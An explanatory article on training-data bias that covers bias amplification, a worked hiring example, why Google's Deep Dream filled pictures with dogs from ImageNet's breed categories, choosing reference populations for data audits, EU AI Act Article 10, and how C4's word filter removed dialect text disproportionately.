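# Training-data bias: how skewed data produce skewed models, and what data audits can reveal

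## How a model takes on the skew of its training data

Training-data bias is a systematic fault in the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. Some kinds of people or things may appear too often or too rarely, or the answers attached to them may be wrong or unfair for one group. Developers give the system a training set, a collection of examples, instead of writing rules for it to follow. Each example usually carries a label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce, such as "whippet" for a photograph or "hired" for a job application. The model picks up regularities in the examples, including ones that nobody intended. Google's Deep Dream program turned clouds into dogs because of the pictures in its training set, and an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon learned from past CVs to mark women down.

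"Bias" has several meanings, so using the narrower word "skew" avoids some confusion. Skew is a difference between the make-up of a dataset, or of a model's outputs, and a stated reference. The reference is often a reference population, meaning the people or things the data should represent. A set of engineer pictures in which 70% show men is skewed only relative to a reference. It overrepresents men by 20 percentage points compared with an even split, but underrepresents them by 15 points compared with the workforce of a country where 85% of engineers are men.

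### Garbage in, garbage out

People usually summarize the problem as "garbage in, garbage out", a phrase from the age of punch cards, but the idea is older. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, recalled in his memoirs that two members of Parliament had asked him whether the machine would give the right answers if he put in the wrong figures. He wrote that he could not understand "the kind of confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question".

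The earliest printed use of the phrase cited in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* is from the Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957. In an article on the Army's computer programmers, one of them, William D. Mellin, explained that a machine cannot correct a sloppy program because it cannot think for itself. The garbage in this case was bad programming. By October 1961, a Virginia newspaper was applying the phrase to the quality of the information fed into a computer, which is how most people use it now.

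Many books credit the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to George Fuechsel, who taught IBM's customers to use its 305 RAMAC computer. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* found little evidence for this. In a 2004 blog comment, Fuechsel wrote that he had come up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959 and had believed ever since that he coined it, but then asked, "Did I?" An anonymous editor added the claim to Wikipedia in 2007, a book later repeated it, and Wikipedia began citing the book in 2011. Fuechsel may well have invented the phrase independently, but the dates he gave are later than the Hammond article.

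Training data may be wrong, like Babbage's "wrong figures", or they may accurately record something that nobody wants repeated. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) retells the case of a medical school whose computer program learned from the admission files of earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the people who made the earlier selections had done so. Those files could have been entirely accurate about whom the school admitted, in which case a check for errors would not have revealed the discrimination.

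*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives an example in which accurate data still produce a disputed result. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" based on perfectly measured and sampled data would show 5% women. Google changed its results to show more. Cleaning the data cannot settle what share the search should show, because the disagreement is about what the results should represent.

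### Learning by reducing the average error

A model is, roughly, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the model makes a prediction for an example, the training program measures how far that prediction lies from the label, and it then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It does this over the whole training set, often many times. What it is driving down is the average error:

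$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of examples, θ the parameters, *x<sub>i</sub>* an example, *y<sub>i</sub>* its label, *f<sub>θ</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) the model's prediction, and ℓ a measure of error. Language models train in much the same way, except that the label is the next word in the text.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes empirical risk minimisation, a training procedure that uses the average error on the sample as a stand-in for the error over all the cases the model might encounter. This is harmless when the sample resembles those cases. Otherwise, the model can reach a tiny average error in training and still do badly in use, and the formula gives no sign of the problem.

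Each example has the same weight, 1/*n*, so a group's influence on the result equals its share of the examples. Split the average into a majority part and a minority part and this becomes easy to see:

$$L=\frac{n_1}{n}\,\bar L_1+\frac{n_0}{n}\,\bar L_0$$

The barred terms are the average errors within each group. Suppose the majority supplies 95% of the examples, and adjusting the model would lower the majority's error rate by 1 percentage point but raise the minority's by 15. The overall error would change by −0.95 + 0.75 = −0.20 points, so training to minimize overall error would favor the adjustment.

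Fitting one group conflicts with fitting another only if the groups differ in a way that matters for the prediction. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, which came out of a 2018 workshop of about 50 experts, gives an example from college admissions. Suppose most students hire tutors, take the SAT entrance exam several times and report only their best score, while a minority does none of this. The same score then means different things in the two groups. If a model cannot tell the groups apart and cannot fit both, it will fit the majority because there are more of them.

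Even a model that could fit both groups tends to fit the majority first. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on the majority examples alone, then continued training on the full set, in which the minority made up about 3%. On average over 30 runs, the model needed 469 further passes through the data to settle on parameters that accounted for both groups. Those parameters differed from the majority-only ones by 0.6%. A model that has barely begun to fit the minority can therefore look fully trained to anyone who watches only the average error. The length of the delay will depend on the model and the data, and 3% is a severe imbalance.

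### Coverage, labels, associations and proxies

Coverage bias means that some groups or things appear too often or too rarely in the data. ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, is a standard example. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They also report that a classifier trained on it did worse at recognising "bridegroom" in photographs from countries such as Pakistan or India. Even a sample that matches the population may include too few examples of a small group, such as one that makes up 5% of the population, for a model to learn from, they add.

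Label bias means that the labels are systematically wrong or unfair for some group. Police data record arrests, not crimes, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that concentrated policing of poorer neighbourhoods skews those records against Black Americans. Medical records similarly miss illnesses that go undiagnosed because of poor access to care. An employer may use promotions to measure skill, but *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) finds two problems with this measure: promotion is not the same as skill, and managers decide who gets promoted.

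Gaps in coverage and biased labels need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that too often misses women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes because the same kind of human rater labeled the new records. More data would average out random errors in the human ratings, but not a consistent bias.

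Two things are associated in a dataset when they occur together more often than they would by chance. The magazine Communications of the ACM reports that ImageNet's photographs strongly associate crabs with dinner plates rather than with their natural habitat. It also gives a more serious example from chest medicine. Scans that show tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older machines, and models learn to connect the disease with the machine's digital signature. Each scan may be labeled with the correct diagnosis, so checking labels one at a time would miss this association.

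A proxy is a feature that carries information about another feature removed from the data. An employer can delete the gender column, but the name of a women's college on a CV still reveals the applicant's gender. Proxies are hard to remove because many also carry relevant information, as the college name does about the applicant's education.

### Seventy per cent or a hundred

How skewed a model's outputs are depends partly on how the model turns what it has learned into an answer. If 70% of the training pictures captioned "engineer" show men, a generator that reproduces proportions will draw men in about 70 of 100 pictures of engineers, while one trained on the same data that always gives its most likely answer will draw men in all 100. This increase in skew from the training data to the outputs is called bias amplification.

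Always guessing the majority class is the most accurate strategy when nothing else is known about a case. If 70% of the engineers in a dataset are men, someone who always guesses "man" for an unseen engineer will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses "man" at random in 70% of cases will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A developer who selects for accuracy on single cases therefore favors the rule that never predicts "woman". Good evidence about the individual case reduces this effect. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows, for a simple family of classifiers, that over-prediction of the more common class grows as the features get worse at telling the classes apart, up to the point where the model predicts only that class.

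Assigning each person the likeliest category also distorts American voter files. Campaigns and researchers often lack voters' race and estimate it from details such as name and address. In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) examined a commercial file whose vendor gave nearly every voter the likeliest label. In North Carolina, where voters can state their race when they register, the share of voters labelled African-American in the file was 28.2% lower than the self-reported share. Poorly calibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of that shortfall, and choosing the likeliest category accounted for the other 11.9. Dong and colleagues also prove that this rule can distort the totals even when the probabilities are correct. Drawing each label at random according to its probability corrects the totals but mislabels more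 individuals.

Generative models can fall anywhere along this range, and they can be compared by the chance that two independent outputs match. For the engineer pictures, counting only gender, that chance is 58% if the generator keeps the proportions and 100% if it always draws a man. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the target's figure from the model's, which gives 42 points for the generator that always draws a man. A positive difference indicates mode collapse, meaning that the outputs repeat themselves more than they should. Earlier work summarised in *Sample What You Say* (2026) found that chatbot-style language models collapse to one answer when asked for a random draw, even though they can describe the requested distribution correctly, and that the collapse gets worse at each later stage of training. Mode collapse does not look like a fixed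 limit of the technology, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* argues that with enough fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples), a model that fits the target data closely must also approach their variety.

A model does more than mirror its data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) goes further, arguing that language models typically exaggerate human biases and also acquire new ones, such as a preference for text that other language models wrote. It concludes that cleaner data would help but would probably not be enough. The commentary is openly a call to action, and Lehr owns equity in a company that works on debiasing. It also acknowledges that nearly all the studies it cites come from outsiders who could not see the training data. Such studies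 can show that a model is more biased than a group of human subjects, but it is harder to establish whether a model is more biased than its training data without access to that data.

### A record of 1,000 applicants

Hiring brings most of these pieces together. Suppose a company has kept the following record of past decisions (the numbers are invented).

| | Applicants | Hired | Rejected | Share hired |
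|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 240 | 560 | 30% |
| Women | 200 | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 740 | 26% |

A model trained on this record, with gender as its only input, will predict a 30% chance of hiring for a man and 10% for a woman, because those predictions minimize its average squared error. If a hired applicant counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0, and the model predicts *p* for every man, its average squared error for men is 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.1 for women. The model predicts this company's decisions as well as its information allows, but problems arise when the company treats those predictions as a measure of merit.

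Using the predictions can widen the gap. If the company interviews the 100 applicants with the highest scores, and at least 100 men have applied, it will interview only men. This turns a three-to-one difference in the record into a total one, much as 70% became 100% with the engineers. If the company instead uses the model to give a yes-or-no answer, with a cutoff of 50%, the model rejects everybody and is still right about 74% of the past cases, so accuracy alone can be a misleading measure.

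More data of the same kind will not help. If we add 600 women whom the same managers judged in the same way, hiring 60 of them, the record will hold 800 men and 800 women, but the model's prediction for women will still be 10%.

Deleting the gender column can leave part of its effect in place. With no other information, the model predicts a 26% chance of being hired for everyone. But suppose the CVs name a college, and 50 of the 200 women went to a women's college, with 5 of the 50 hired. The model will then predict 10% for those 50 applicants and about 27% for the other 950.

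The table doesn't show whether the 10% hiring rate for women was unfair. If the company had hired women at the men's rate, it would have hired 60 instead of 20. The difference of 40 might reflect prejudice, or women might have applied mostly for jobs with fewer openings, or both. Finding out requires knowing who made the decisions and on what grounds, which the table doesn't record.

### The order of the work

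The table lets us calculate a one-feature model's skew directly from its data, but nobody can yet do this in general for real systems. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a science of how models change during training, describes current practice as trial and error: people measure bias after training and try to fix it, but they cannot say in advance which change to the data would produce the distribution they want. So anyone who needs to know whether a dataset will skew a model has to examine both the dataset and the model.

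An auditor first chooses a reference population, because 20% women among the applicants is a skew relative to the general population but may not be one relative to the people qualified for the post. The auditor then counts the examples and checks the labels, finding out who decided "hired" and what they knew. These steps belong to a data audit, which examines the training set's sources, contents, labels and associations. The next step is to find out whether a pattern in the outputs comes from a pattern in the examples or from something else, such as a best-guess rule. Testing the finished model, for instance with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender, is an output audit and needs no access to the training set. Then somebody corrects the data or the model and runs the tests again. The repeat tests are easy to skip, but a company that had deleted the gender column and stopped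 there would still be marking down 50 women for their college.

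## Why Deep Dream turned pictures into dogs

Researchers can trace a skew in Google's Deep Dream from the training set to the output because almost everything about it is public, including the list of categories, the number of photographs in each, and the program's code. The dogs in its pictures come from a decision that the organizers of a computer vision contest made in 2012, three years before Deep Dream existed.

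### A side contest for dog breeds

The full ImageNet dataset holds about 14 million labeled photographs in 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database of English words. In 2010 its makers began a yearly contest in which research teams trained programs on a subset of 1,000 categories, and the programs then had to name the objects in new photographs. People usually mean this subset when they say "ImageNet".

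*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the contest's organizers chose its categories. For 2010 they picked categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of them, because the contest now asked programs to locate objects as well as name them, and a category like "New Zealand beach" is hard to locate within a picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which brought the number of breeds to 120, so about 30 must have been on the list already.

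The organizers wanted to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. Hertzmann points out in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* that a program that can tell a lobster from a teakettle may still be unable to tell a miniature schnauzer from a dalmatian. Earlier datasets of this kind had used birds or clothing, and Hertzmann gives no particular reason why the organizers chose dogs. Rhizome, a digital art organization, guessed in 2015 that dog breeds might have made the contest more appealing to the public.

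A small side contest also used the breeds. ImageNet (2012) announced it on the contest's web page on 7 May 2012. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), a set of slides from the workshop that followed, reports results from only three teams. The task moved to a separate challenge in 2013, but the breeds stayed on the main list, each with as many pictures as any other category. That list has not changed since 2012.

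### Twelve percent of the pictures

The 120 breeds make up 12% of the categories, but their share of the pictures may differ because the categories vary in size. Each category has between 732 and 1,300 training pictures, out of 1,281,167 in total, so the 120 breeds could account for anything from 87,840 pictures (6.9%) to 156,000 (12.2%).

*The Application of Two-level Attention Models in Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) gives a count of 153,773 photographs of 118 dog breeds. This includes 50 photographs per breed that the organizers set aside for testing. Without them, 147,873 remain, or 11.5% of the training set. The list of 120 includes two wild species, the dhole and the African hunting dog, which may be why some people count 118.

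This works out at about 1,253 pictures per breed, slightly fewer than the average of about 1,285 for the other categories. There are a great many breeds, but none has an unusually large number of pictures.

Whether 12% is a skew depends on what it is compared with. The organizers wanted a set that would test fine distinctions, and 120 similar categories are not a fault for that purpose. But dogs probably make up far less than 12% of the photographs people take, or of what they see in a day. Deep Dream made pictures with a network that had learned to name objects for a contest, and nobody had chosen the training data for making pictures.

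### How the program changes a picture

According to Miller's *DeepDream*, Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google in Zurich, wrote the first version of Deep Dream on the night of 18 May 2015. He tested it on a photograph of a cat and a beagle, using only the part with the cat. The result was an animal with two sets of eyes on its head, another on its haunches, and doglike features all over its body.

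The network behind such pictures is a stack of layers, each containing many units. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the layer below. The activation is high when the picture contains the pattern the unit detects. Units in the lowest layers detect edges and strokes, and units in higher layers detect eyes, faces or whole objects.

Training adjusts the parameters and leaves the pictures alone. Deep Dream does the reverse. Google's code, of which Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* is a copy, works like this:

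1. Choose a layer. The default is one near the middle of the network.
2. Run the picture through the network up to that layer and record the activations.
3. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect them. This set of numbers is the gradient.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activations, which is called gradient ascent. In one step, each color value moves by 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255.
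5. Do this ten times, then enlarge the picture and start again, for four sizes in all.

The quantity that the program increases is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared activations:

$$J(x)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k a_k(x)^2$$

Here *x* is the picture and *a<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the activation of unit *k* in the chosen layer. Its gradient explains most of what happens next:

$$\nabla J(x)=\sum_k a_k(x)\,\nabla a_k(x)$$

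Each term ∇*a<sub>k</sub>* is the change to the picture that would most increase the activation of unit *k*. The program weights it by the unit's current activation, so units that already respond strongly have the most influence on the next version of the picture, and units at zero have none.

As an invented example, suppose a patch of cloud gives a bird unit an activation of 0.3 and a car unit 0.1. The bird pattern then gets three times the weight of the car pattern. If each step raises both activations by 20%, after ten steps the bird unit is at about 1.9 and the car unit at 0.6. The ratio is unchanged, but the gap has grown from 0.2 to 1.2, and a resemblance that nobody would have noticed is now obvious. In *Inceptionism*, the blog post that made the method famous, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe the same feedback loop, in which a cloud that looks slightly like a bird looks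 more like one after each pass, until a detailed bird appears in the sky.

Squaring the activations is not necessary to produce dreamlike pictures. TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, an official tutorial for a later version of the program, produces them by increasing the plain average of the activations.

Deep Dream works on copies of the picture at several sizes. At the default settings, it starts with a copy about 36% as wide as the original, so the shapes that emerge there are large in the finished picture. It then enlarges the new detail, adds it to a sharper copy of the original, and continues, which puts smaller animals inside the larger ones. With only one size, according to TensorFlow, the patterns all come out at the same scale and the picture looks noisy.

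The program can also zoom in slightly on its own output and run again. After enough rounds, the starting image no longer matters and can even be random noise. According to Jovian's copy, some patterns appear more often than others. Since noise contains no dogs, this imbalance must come from the network and the procedure.

### Networks trained on places and cars

If the training set determines what appears, a network trained on different photographs should produce different things. Some of the pictures in the post by Mordvintsev and his co-authors came from a network trained on photographs of places that researchers at MIT had collected, and these pictures show buildings and landscapes. When Google released the code two weeks later, users could plug in other networks. Tyka's *Deepdream/Inceptionism* soon listed a comparison of three networks, trained on ImageNet, places and cars. Hertzmann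 reproduces examples from the places and cars networks. These examples contain structures resembling buildings and cars but no dogs.

This is good evidence, especially the comparison with the places network, which had the same design as the ImageNet one (both are versions of GoogLeNet, which won the contest in 2014). The program and the design stayed the same, the photographs changed, and the dogs disappeared. However, the comparison was made by eye, using pictures that enthusiasts picked out, and nobody in these accounts counted anything. It also does not show which property of the ImageNet photographs produced the dogs, because the places network's photographs differed in all of them at once.

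### More tools than dogs

The usual explanation is that the network was trained on many pictures of dogs. Hertzmann says that if 12% of everything you had ever seen were dogs, you would be preoccupied with dogs too. He also mentions that household objects are numerous in the dataset but do not appear much in Deep Dream's pictures, which is a difficulty for this explanation. The table combines the category counts from Deng and colleagues' slides with Hertzmann's description of what appears.

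| Group | Categories out of 1,000 | In Deep Dream pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments (a broad group of useful objects) | 358 | Household objects appear less |
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | Very common |
| Vehicles | 67 | Appear |
| Birds | 59 | Appear |
| Buildings and other structures | 58 | Appear |

Even if all 67 vehicles also count as instruments, 291 other kinds of instrument remain. At the average category size, these would account for about 370,000 photographs, two and a half times as many as there are of dogs. If only the number of pictures in a group mattered, we would expect Deep Dream to fill clouds with instruments such as corkscrews and hair dryers.

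Google's own explanation has a similar problem. In their post, Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that their network tended to interpret shapes as animals because it had been "trained mostly on images of animals". *Bugs in the Data* (2022) counts 398 animal categories out of 1,000, and *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) counts 522 categories of man-made things. Unless the post was describing some other network, "mostly" is wrong, since animals made up only about 40% of the categories.

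The explanation may still hold if what counts is the number of pictures that resemble one another. Dogs look much alike, while "instruments" covers many different objects. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) groups categories that look alike, and its lists contain 4 kinds of chair, 3 of telephone and 2 of table, but 31 of toy dog alone. There are also only 5 kinds of domestic cat, which may be why Mordvintsev's cat took on the features of a dog. Hertzmann suggests something similar, noting that all birds have eyes and beaks, while a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common.

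The gradient shows how resemblance could have such an effect. A change that raises one unit's activation also raises the activations of other units that detect similar patterns. Suppose *m* units overlap in this way, so that a change which raises one of them by 1 raises each of the others by ρ. If they all start at the same level, each grows at a rate proportional to

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

whereas a unit that shares nothing with any other grows at a rate proportional to 1. Ten units with ρ = 0.5 would grow 5.5 times as fast as a unit on its own. If the lone unit gained 5% per step, the ten would gain 27.5%, and after ten steps they would be about 11 times as active as at the start, against 1.6 times for the lone unit. Real networks are less tidy, since the overlaps change as the picture does. But this gives a reason why ten units for snouts and eyes could overrun a picture when ten units for unrelated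 household objects would not.

Some of the creatures may be less doglike than people think. *Bugs in the Data* counts 93 categories of wild mammals. With the dogs, that makes more than 200 mammal categories, most of them animals with fur, two eyes and a muzzle. A unit that detects furry faces could help identify many of these animals, and a viewer who sees such a face in a cloud will probably call it a dog.

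### Norfolk terriers and Norwich terriers

The labels may matter as much as the number of pictures. A network trained to label 150,000 photographs simply "dog" could rely on whatever separates dogs from everything else. With 120 labels, it needs to detect the shape of an ear, the length of a muzzle and the texture of a coat. The training error also treats mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier as no better than mistaking it for an object that isn't a dog.

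Dog breeds are hard to tell apart. Göring, Freytag and colleagues (2013), who entered the side contest, explain in *Fine-grained Categorization* that different breeds of husky look almost the same, while Great Danes come in very different colors. In *The Application of Two-level Attention Models in Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, a standard network trained on all 1,000 categories misidentified 39.5% of the dogs when choosing only among breeds, but 19.2% of the birds when choosing only among types of bird. The dog error rate was higher partly because there were twice as many breeds as types of bird.

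GoogLeNet, the design that Deep Dream used, became very good at telling similar animals apart. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the network with a person who had practiced on 500 pictures and then labeled 1,500 new ones, with five guesses allowed for each picture. The person did better overall, with an error rate of 5.1% against the network's 6.8%. But fine distinctions among dogs, monkeys, snakes and birds caused 28 of the person's errors and only 7 of the network's. To beat a practiced human at this, the network must have many features for distinguishing similar animals, and Deep Dream amplifies those features.

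The reason for the many faces is less certain. Göring and colleagues found that heads were the easiest part of a dog to detect reliably, because the rest of the body appears in so many positions, and their program found heads by searching for two eyes and a nose. Rhizome connected this with the eyes in Deep Dream pictures. But the program Göring and colleagues used was hand-built and quite unlike GoogLeNet, and it got more information from the whole picture than from the head. On a scale where a perfect score is 100%, the head region alone scored 7.3%, the whole picture 19.3%, and all the features combined 25.2%. Faces evidently help to identify a breed, but we can't infer from this result how far GoogLeNet relied on them.

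An experiment could separate the effect of the number of dog pictures from that of the number of breeds. One network would train on the same photographs with every breed relabeled "dog", which would remove the fine distinctions without changing the number of dog pictures. Another would keep the 120 breed labels but use only a tenth of the dog pictures. Researchers could then count the units that respond to dogs in each network, and in one trained on places, which would be more informative than looking at dream pictures. Without such a test, the breed labels look like an important part of the explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial because the organizers added the pictures and the labels in the same year, and the network reflects both.

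### The choice of layer

The dogs also depend on which layer of the network the user picks, a choice that has nothing to do with the data. With a lower layer, the same network fills the same sky with strokes and textures, which Jovian's copy compares to an impressionist painting. Hertzmann notes that the dogs became more common as people made more pictures with the higher layers.

Changing the objective can have a similar effect. The code lets the user supply a second picture as a guide, and its example uses a photograph of flowers. The program then increases only the activations that match those of the guide, which changes the style of the result without changing the training set. The network is still skewed, but the output no longer shows the skew in the same way.

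Many people never touched these settings. The software was difficult to install, and within about a month Tyka could list seven websites that would process uploaded photographs. The sites probably kept Google's defaults, in which case their users got the middle layer and the 120 dog breeds.

The layer affects whether animal parts appear at all, and the training set affects which animals they belong to. An auditor who tested only the lower layers would have found no dogs and might have concluded that nothing was wrong with the data.

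### Dumbbells with arms and fish with fingers

Mordvintsev and colleagues also ran the method with a particular category as the target. They started from random noise and changed it until the network classified it as, for example, a banana, while keeping neighboring pixels related, as they are in real photographs. For "dumbbell" they got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that perhaps none of the training images showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

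This is skew by association, like the link between tuberculosis and older scanners. Unlike the dogs, it did not come from having too many pictures of one subject in the training set. If an arm appears in nearly every picture labeled "dumbbell", detecting the arm lowers the training error just as detecting the weights does, and nothing in the procedure specifies which of the two the label refers to.

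The blog AI Weirdness describes a similar case involving the tench, a freshwater fish. Researchers at the University of Tübingen trained a network to recognize images and had it mark the parts of the picture that mattered most for identifying a tench. It marked human fingers, because most of the training pictures showed people posing with a tench they had caught. BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, had a similar problem. Its pictures of tench showed people with far too many fingers holding something green and speckled. Its pictures of microphones were mostly dramatic stage lighting and human shapes, probably because the microphone takes up so little of a typical concert photograph.

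People appear in these pictures even though hardly any of the categories are for people. Hertzmann found three that are, including "scuba diver", though Rhizome had thought there were no humans in the set. (The full ImageNet has many more such categories, which later audits examined.) Everyone else is in the background of pictures labeled as something else, so a count of the labels won't include them.

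*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, which analyzes the mistakes of more than 900 classifiers, attributes about 15% of their errors on man-made objects to such associations. That figure leaves out cases where an association led to the right answer, as usually happens when a classifier recognizes a tench by the fingers of the person holding it.

### Why a balance check would have passed

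A common first check on a training set is to compare the sizes of its categories, and ImageNet does well on it. The largest category holds 0.10% of the pictures and the smallest 0.06%, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the year before, categories ranged from 384 to 1,300 pictures, or 3.4 to 1. By this measure, the dataset became better balanced in the same year that it gained 90 breeds of dog.

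A check of the labels would also have found little. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures and found 5 wrong labels, an accuracy of 99.7%. Labelers were told to accept a picture if it contained the object, whatever else was in it. That was a sensible way to get varied photographs, but it also admitted pictures of anglers holding tench, with their fingers in view.

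To measure the share of dogs, an auditor would have to group the categories before counting them, and the answer depends on the grouping. Without grouping, each breed makes up about 0.1% of the categories. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* groups them by appearance, on the grounds that things close together in WordNet often look nothing alike. This spreads the dogs over 15 partly overlapping groups, the largest of which, toy dogs, has 3% of the categories. WordNet's heading "canine" has 13%, and animals as a whole make up about 40%.

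Which of these figures is the right one depends on what the model is used for. For an app that identifies dog breeds in photographs, the size of each individual category matters, and ImageNet's category sizes are fine. If a program draws whatever a cloud most resembles, all the dog categories should be counted together, because viewers will see a dog rather than a specific breed such as a Norwich terrier.

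## Deciding what a dataset should contain and counting what it does contain

Skew is a difference from some reference, so an auditor has to decide what the data should represent before counting what they contain. Errors can then enter the count at several points, and they are sometimes larger than the skew being measured.

### One dataset and four references

Suppose a company wants to train a program that ranks applicants for a technician's job. It has 2,000 past applications, and 400 of them (20%) came from people over 50. The table compares that share with four possible references. All the figures are invented.

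| Reference | Share over 50 | Difference in the dataset | Dataset share ÷ reference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults in the country | 42% | −22 points | 0.48 |
| Users of the job site where the company advertises | 24% | −4 points | 0.83 |
| Qualified applicants | 15% | +5 points | 1.33 |
| Equal shares for three age bands | 33.3% | −13.3 points | 0.60 |

The same 400 applications are far too few, nearly right or too many, depending on the row. The answer also depends on how large a difference counts as a skew. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) call a country overrepresented in a dataset if its share is at least 1.5 times its share in the reference, and underrepresented if it is less than two thirds. By that rule, the over-50s are underrepresented relative to all adults and to equal shares, but not to the other two references. An earlier study of language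 models used a factor of 3, by which none of the four rows would count as a skew.

The choice should depend on what the model is for. A hiring model will be used to rank the people who apply, so they are the natural reference for judging whether its training data contain the right mix of cases. Restricting the reference to qualified applicants makes sense only if the company can define "qualified" without relying on its past hiring decisions. Otherwise, those decisions become the standard. Equal shares are instead meant to give the model enough examples of each group to learn from.

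A picture generator may have no population to match, because people disagree about what it should show. According to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of audits of these generators, researchers typically compare the outputs with equal shares or with occupation statistics. The survey criticizes some of them for adopting equal shares without justifying that target. It is safer to choose the reference before counting, because a company that wants its data to pass could otherwise pick a reference the data already match, such as the users of the job site.

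### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The law narrows the choice for some systems. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include programs for recruiting staff. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training data to suit the system's intended purpose, be "sufficiently representative", and have as few errors and gaps as possible. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and take account of the place and setting of that use. For the technician's job, this points to the people likely to apply there rather than the adult population.

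The developer's procedures must cover where the data came from, how people labeled and cleaned them, what biases the data might contain, what gaps remain, and how the developer will address these problems. They must also cover the assumptions about what the data should measure and represent, which comes close to requiring a stated reference population. The article does not set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

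As of December 2026, these requirements do not apply yet. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management. Developers therefore still lack an official test of whether a dataset is representative enough.

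### What the makers collected and what they filtered out

C4 is a large collection of web text that Google made for training language models. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reconstructed how Google built it. Google began with the pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, gathered in April 2019. About 1.1 billion of these were in English. Filters for very short pages, placeholder text and the like left 395 million documents. A last filter removed every document containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which left 365 million.

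Unexpectedly, the website that supplied the most text was Google's patent search. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of the text in those patents is probably machine translation. About 51% of a sample of pages were hosted in the United States. Nigeria, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03% as many pages as the United States. However, where a page is hosted is a poor guide to where its author lives.

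The word list, originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine, removed some varieties of English more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to assign each document to a variety of English, then compared the collection before and after filtering. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak, and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Much of the removed text was harmless. When the researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups dealt with medicine, science or law.

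The list also removed a disproportionate share of long documents. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the words, so a removed document was on average more than three times as long as one that stayed. We would expect this from a rule that removes a document for a single listed word, since a longer text has more chances to contain one.

More recent filters often use a trained model instead of a word list, but the problem remains. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 such filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English than White-aligned English. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they found. The filters reduced harmful content, but also reduced how often groups vulnerable to discrimination appeared in the data. OpenAI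 found a similar side effect when it filtered the training images for its image generator DALL-E 2.

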